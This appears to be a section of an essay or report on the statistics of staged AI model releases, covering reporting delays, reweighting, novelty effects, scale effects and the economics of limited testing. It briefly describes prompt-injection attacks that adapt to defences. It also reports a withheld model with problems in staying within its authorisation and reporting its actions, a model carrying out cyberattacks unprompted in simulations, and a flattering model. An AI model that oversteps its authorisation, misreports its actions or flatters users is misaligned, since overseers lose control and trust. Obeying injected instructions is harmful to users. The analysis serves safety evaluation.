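A small canary makes a single case more informative. If 1% of conversations go to the new version and the only severe case of the week is among them, there is a 1% chance of that happening by luck. But this assumes the company looks equally hard for cases in both groups, and engineers tend to watch a canary much more closely. The inference is also weaker if the company watches for 20 kinds of incident, since any one of them could turn up in the canary by chance.

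People have to investigate severe harms case by case. The company's plan can list incidents that pause a release immediately, such as a death that follows a conversation or a model giving working instructions for a weapon. Reviewers then read the conversation and replay it many times through both the old and new versions. If the old version gives the same dangerous answer just as often, rolling back won't help, and the company needs a safeguard for both.

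Medical trials work in a similar way. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial whose main outcome was a score for thinking and memory. It tested atabecestat, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease. The researchers stopped the trial after enrolling 557 of a planned 1,650 people because some had serious rises in liver enzymes.

Reports of some harms take days or weeks to reach the company, and during a rollout this delay makes the new version look safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week, one in 1,000 leads to a harm on either version, and people report half of the harms in the same week and the rest a week later. If the new version's share of conversations goes from 1% one week to 10% the next, the company receives 55 reports about the new version in the second week, or 0.55 per 1,000 conversations, and 945 about the old version, or 1.05 per 1,000.

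| By the end of week 2 | New version | Old version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 110,000 | 1,890,000 |
| Harms that happened | 110 | 1,890 |
| Harms reported so far | 60 | 1,440 |
| Reported harms per 100,000 | 55 | 76 |

The new version appears 28% safer because most of its conversations are recent. The company can avoid this by giving every conversation the same reporting window, such as seven days, and leaving out conversations whose window is still open. In the example, that means comparing week 1 only, when both versions had 100 harms per 100,000. The company counts a conversation as harmless if no one reports a harm before its window closes, so a window that is too short misses late reports. Lindon and Malek note the same problem with sign-ups, where a short window counts slow customers as refusals. A risk budget also has to include harms that people haven't reported yet,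 or the algorithm will widen the rollout too fast. Each stage should last longer than the reporting window.

### When good luck decides the pace

Every rule in this section widens a release after good results, which are sometimes due to luck. Suppose two versions have the same harm rate, 35 per 100,000 conversations, and a stage has 100,000 conversations on each. The standard error of the difference is about 8.4 per 100,000. If the company widens only when the new version looks safer, the releases it widens will show an average first-stage reduction of 6.7 per 100,000, or 19%, even though the true reduction is zero.

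Adding later data reduces this error but doesn't remove it. In the table, a chatbot has a million conversations in each of two stages, and the new version handles 10% of them in the first. The company raises that share to 50% for the second stage if the first goes well by chance, and keeps it at 10% if the first goes badly by chance. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the new version's true rate is 35 throughout.

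| Harm on the new version, per 100,000 | Lucky first stage | Unlucky first stage | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage | 29 | 41 | 35 |
| Second stage | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| All conversations added together | 34 | 38 | 36 |
| Weighted by assignment probability | 32 | 38 | 35 |
| Second stage only | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Adding all the conversations together gives 36 on average, because the company collects plenty of new data after good luck, which dilutes it, and little after bad luck. The analyst can remove this error because the software knows the probability with which it assigned each user. For each stage, with N conversations and a probability p of getting the new version, the estimate is

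effect = (1 ÷ N) × [ harmful on new ÷ p − harmful on old ÷ (1 − p) ]

Suppose p, the share of traffic sent to the new version, is 10%, and there are 35 harmful conversations on the new version and 315 on the old. Dividing each count by its version's share of traffic gives 350 for both, so the estimated effect is zero. The analyst then averages the estimates across stages, weighting each by the stage's total traffic, as is done to avoid Simpson's paradox. This works no matter how the early results influenced p, provided that p is never 0 or 1 and the total traffic doesn't depend on those results.

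The weighting is right on average over lucky and unlucky releases, but a company usually announces only the ones it widened. Among those, the weighted estimate of 32 is even further from the truth than the simple total of 34. To report how safe a released version is, a company should therefore add a final stage that keeps both versions running at 50% for a period fixed in advance, and calculate the published estimate from that stage alone. In the specimen plan, this is the four-week stage at 50%. The company loses little by leaving out the earlier data, since the 1% and 10% stages have few conversations on the new version.

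If the company ends the final stage early because the results look good, its estimate will again tend to overstate the effect, as Tyson and colleagues warn about trials stopped for striking interim results. A confidence sequence still contains the true value 95% of the time whenever the company stops, so after an early stop it should publish the whole interval, not only the estimate in the middle.

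## Carrying an early result to full release

A four-week comparison that gives half of users a new version can accurately estimate how the version affected participants during those weeks. The effect may change when the company releases the version to everybody for months or years, because later users differ from early ones, people change their habits, attackers learn, and some effects depend on how many people have the system.

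### Early users and later users

Even a randomised test includes only the people who open the product while the test is running. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (2019) points out that frequent users are more likely to be included, which biases the estimate of the average effect.

*Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (Wang, Huang and Han, 2025) describes how the Chinese social media app WeChat tested a search algorithm that favoured content people had viewed in the previous week. Over nine days, 333,870 people entered the test. The estimated effect on clicks was positive for the first four days, then fell until it was indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues think heavy users arrived first and benefited more because the algorithm had more of their recent activity to work with.

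The developer can correct for this by reweighting. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and after three days a quarter of them have entered a test that randomly assigns each person to the old or new version.

| | Daily users | Occasional users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All users | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| Entered the test so far | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Extra people harmed by the new version, per 10,000 | 2 | 12 |

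Daily users are 60% of the test but only 20% of the population. The uncorrected estimate is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6 extra people harmed per 10,000. To estimate the effect on everybody, the analyst uses the population's shares instead:

effect on everyone = Σ (type's share of all users) × (effect on that type)

This gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10, so the uncorrected figure understates the harm by 40%. The analyst can get the same answer by weighting each person by one divided by the chance that someone of their type has entered the test. Here the weights are 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33 for daily users and 1 ÷ 0.125 = 8 for occasional ones.

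Reweighting makes the estimate noisier because it relies heavily on the smaller group. If outcomes vary equally in both groups, the 250,000 people in the test provide only as much information as a random sample of 150,000. Reweighting also assumes that the occasional users who entered early resemble those who didn't. The two may differ if, for example, some early entrants opened the chatbot that week because of a crisis.

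Wang and colleagues report that, on 600 WeChat experiments, their version of this method raised the rate of correctly detected improvements by 28–37% and cut the false positive rate by 17–29%. They advise against ending a test until every type of user has had a reasonable chance to enter.

### Users who are missing

If no occasional users had entered the test, the calculation would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × an unknown number. The weight for occasional users would be one divided by zero. Adding more daily users would make the estimate of 2 more precise but would not help estimate the unknown number. Positivity is the requirement that every type of user has some chance of being included.

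Vetted access deliberately violates this requirement. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google had limited Gemini 4 Argon to a small group. Google's checks were meant to keep out the people whose misuse it feared. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's public users would try to use it for fraud, and a new model raises their chance of success from 10% to 30%. Full release would then add 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 percentage points to the share of users who succeed at fraud, or 20 more per 10,000 users. A vetted stage with no fraudsters would record no increase whether or not the model gave fraudsters extra help.

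The developer can estimate parts of this calculation separately. It can pay testers to imitate fraudsters and measure roughly how much the model helps them, and it can use logs from an earlier public model to estimate how many people attempt fraud with it. Both estimates are approximate, because testers may be more or less skilled than real fraudsters, and a more capable model may attract more fraudsters.

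For other harms, the developer can add a random sample of ordinary users to the vetted stage. It could draw 20,000 of its 10 million public users, give the new model to a random half and keep the others on the old one. If safeguards wrongly blocked 1% of the users with the new model over two weeks, the developer would see about 100 cases and could estimate that the rate was between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

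The added risk would be small if the danger came from very few people. If ten of the 10 million could carry out a serious attack with the model, the chance that any of them got access would be about 1%. But the company would almost certainly learn nothing about those ten from the sample.

### Novelty and habit

People react differently to a system after a month than they do on the first day. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment that gave some users of a chatbot platform a version with a relationship-oriented persona. The persona increased the time people spent in sessions by 9.3% in the first six days, 6.4% in the next six and 2.6% in the last six. Its effect on the variety of things people used the chatbot for grew from 4.6% to over 50%.

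A system's effect on wellbeing can grow while its appeal fades. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to chatbots that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to them for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

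Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks. A company that compared the versions for only a day would have measured most of their appeal but missed most of the attachment that developed later.

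Habit can weaken the workplace checks that make an AI system safe. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in which an AI assistant suggested replies to customer service agents at Alibaba. The share of suggestions that agents sent without editing rose steadily during the trial. Suppose 2% of suggestions contain a serious mistake, and agents send 10% of suggestions unedited in the first week but 30% two months later. Serious mistakes that reach customers unedited would triple, from 2 to 6 per 1,000 suggestions, even though the model is the same.

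Users also change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) distinguishes a new model's effect on a fixed set of prompts from its effect once users have adjusted their prompts to it. In an invented example, a new chatbot halves the rate of harm in conversations about health, and people gradually trust it with more of them.

| | Old version | New version, first week | New version, after users adjust |
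| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of conversations about health | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Harmful per 10,000 health conversations | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful per 10,000 other conversations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful per 10,000 overall | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Harm falls 26% in the first week, and replaying old conversations through the new model would show the same fall. Later, harm is 16% higher than on the old version. The total change of +0.3 is a fall of 0.5 on the old mix of questions plus a rise of 0.8 from the new mix. Whether people are worse off also depends on where they would otherwise have asked their health questions.

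According to Li, users' adjustment can't reverse the result if the improvement on the old mix is at least as large as the shift in the mix multiplied by the gap between the new model's best and worst rates. In the example, the shift is 0.2 and the gap is 4, so the product is 0.8, which is more than the improvement of 0.5. If health conversations had risen only to 20%, the product would have been 0.4 and the new version would still have been safer. A company can estimate the likely shift from its past releases, but only if it sorts conversations finely enough to detect it.

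Reversals seem to be uncommon in ordinary product tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought that effects often change in size but rarely in direction. It also cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months 95% of the time.

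I would be too quick, though, to apply that 95% to safety.

These experiments measured how much people used a product. Teams usually stop tests early when the effects are very large, so the long experiments are not a representative sample. Sigerson and colleagues' exceptions also include changes to content quality, which resemble safety measures. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A company that stopped the test after a month would have concluded that the filters reduced activity.

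A company can measure a delayed harm by keeping a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdback, on the old version for as long as the harm takes to develop. Counting rare harms this way is inefficient, but measuring harm with a questionnaire takes far fewer people. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in a dependence score with 80% power takes 7.84 × 2 ÷ 0.1², or about 1,600 people per group. If half of those invited respond, the company needs to keep about 3,200 people on the old version for six months.

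### Attackers who adapt

Attackers adapt to safeguards, so a safeguard's measured benefit tends to shrink. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads. On one small model, the highest attack success rate averaged 21.7% across defences when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when attackers adapted to the defence.

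A small stage probably understates this problem, because attackers gain little by defeating a filter that protects 1% of accounts. After full release, a working method is useful on every account, and people share it. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month, and a filter stops 95 in the first month, 80 in the second and 60 in the third. Extrapolating from the first month gives 15 successes over the three months, but 65 attempts succeed. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends measuring the cumulative harm from attackers who adapt, instead of relying on a fixed set of tests.

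The developer can adapt too, which is a good argument for early stages. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which any defence that never changes misses at least one attack. If the defender repairs a gap after each round and never reopens an old one, it eventually covers any finite list of attacks. In practice, a new AI model can reopen old gaps, and attackers may find new methods faster than the developer fixes them. But a developer that has learned to detect and repair failures at the 1% stage should be able to do so faster at full release.

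### Effects that depend on scale

Some effects appear only when most people have a system. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this in Denmark, using the two-level design with regions as the clusters. The experiment had about 92,000 participants and gave unemployed people personalised advice. An online dashboard showed them how many jobs were open in their field, suggested other occupations based on the successful moves of similar workers, or did both.

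In regions where fewer than half of job seekers got advice, it raised their working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the next year. Where more than 75% got it, their hours and earnings were about the same as the comparison group's. The advice had sent similar people to the same vacancies, where they competed with each other. An agency that had tested the advice only on a low share of job seekers would have expected a gain of about 9% from full release, but the actual gain would have been roughly zero.

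AI systems that give many people similar advice could have the same problem. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) simulated a tool that recommends high schools to students in New York City. When 20% of students followed the recommendations, the average acceptance rate for students with a medium chance of admission fell from 63.8% to 49.0% at the programmes concerned. In theory, a loss could also be delayed. In the mathematical model in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026), generative AI first raises a population's welfare and then pushes it below its starting level, but nobody has measured this pattern.

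A developer can look for these effects by randomly giving regions different shares, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, before releasing the system everywhere.

A holdback can't replace this design. In the earlier coding-assistant example, spillover would cause a 5% holdback to show a reduction of 10 security flaws per 1,000 programmers instead of the full 18.

### When a limited release is worth it

Economists have asked when a developer should test on a few people before deciding about everyone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model the decision in two periods:

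1. The developer releases the system to some or all of the population. The more people have it, the more likely society is to learn how harmful it is.
2. The developer uses what it has learned to release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

If the expected benefit per user exceeds the expected harm to society, the best policy is to release to everyone immediately. Otherwise a limited release can still be worthwhile, because its results may show that the system is safer than expected. Write b for the benefit per user, H for the uncertain harm per user, and h for its average. For a system with h greater than b, the value of testing on μ of N people is

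β × (chance of learning) × N × E[max(b − H, 0)] − (1 − β) × μ × (h − b)

Here β is the weight on the second period, which is usually much longer than the first. The first term is the gain from being able to release the system if it turns out well. The second term is the expected loss during the test.

Suppose b is 10 and H is equally likely to be 4 or 24, so h is 14. There are a million people, testing on 100,000 of them is certain to reveal H, and β is 0.9. After the test, the company has a half chance of gaining 6 per person and otherwise withdraws the system, so the expected gain is 0.9 × 1,000,000 × 3 = 2.7 million. The expected loss during the test is 0.1 × 100,000 × 4 = 40,000. Testing is therefore worth 2.66 million, compared with 2.3 million for releasing to everyone immediately and nothing for never releasing. If H were certain to be 14, there would be nothing to learn and the test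 would only do harm.

The benefit of testing depends on being able to withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by setting β to 0, which removes the first term. The best policy is then to allow a release if its expected benefit at least equals its expected harm, and to forbid it otherwise.

They also find that developers release too widely, because developers bear only part of the harm and tend to be more optimistic than the rest of society. Their solution is for a regulator to require a limited test and then approve or forbid full release. But in the first version of the paper (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), where developers could choose how novel to make a system, approval or mandatory testing wasn't enough. Adding liability for harm to mandatory testing came close to the best outcome.

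The model assumes that the difference between short-run and long-run harm is a random error that averages zero, which this section has given reasons to doubt. If the test leaves out attackers, or ends before people become dependent, the error is systematic and the test makes the system look safer than it is. The paper's example of limited testing, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, included only vetted organisations.

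### Hosted models and published weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Withdrawing the model doesn't undo the harm already done, but it stops the harm from growing. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, people can copy them and keep using the model whatever the company later learns. Giving the weights to only 1% of users doesn't limit the release to those users, because any of them can pass the files on.

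A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first host the model and run a randomised comparison. This can show how ordinary users respond, but only to the model combined with the company's filters, monitoring and account bans. People who download the weights can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. Nobody can do that to a hosted model without the company's help, so the comparison doesn't include such users, and reweighting the results can't correct for their absence. The decision to publish therefore has to rest mainly on tests in which evaluators remove the safeguards and try to make the model cause harm.

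### False confidence

Critics of staged release can object that uneventful stages make a company confident about catastrophic risks that those stages could hardly have detected. They are right that such stages provide little evidence about these risks. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a flaw that leads to a catastrophe once in every 100 million conversations. It runs a stage of a million conversations and sees no catastrophe. A flawed model would also complete that stage without a catastrophe 99% of the time, so the chance that the model is flawed falls only to about 9.9%.

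If the early users are vetted and only attackers can trigger the flaw, a stage without incidents is no evidence that the flaw is absent. A manager may still feel much safer after five successful stages, and by then customers are waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues quote OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, as saying that the only way to address risks including cyberattacks and biology is "to ship product and learn". That approach is reasonable for wrong refusals or flattery, but for a catastrophe it would mean learning from the event the company wanted to prevent.

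Defenders of staged release can reply that it was never meant to be the only evidence. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that internal testing had found problems with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its actions to users. On the day OpenAI confirmed the decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which the already public GPT-6 Astra carried out cyberattacks unprompted significantly more often than two earlier models. Neither the internal testing nor the simulations required a comparison of users.

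In KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called independent tests "critical" because AI companies can't be relied on alone. Outside testers can search for dangerous abilities that a small release stage would miss. A staged release can measure things that simulations handle poorly, such as how people's habits change and how often safeguards block legitimate work.

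The reply works only if a company keeps the two kinds of evidence separate when it decides. It can do this by listing in its pre-specified plan how much a clean stage would change its estimate of each serious risk. In the example above, the entry would be "from 10% to 9.9%", and the company would have to justify full release with other evidence.
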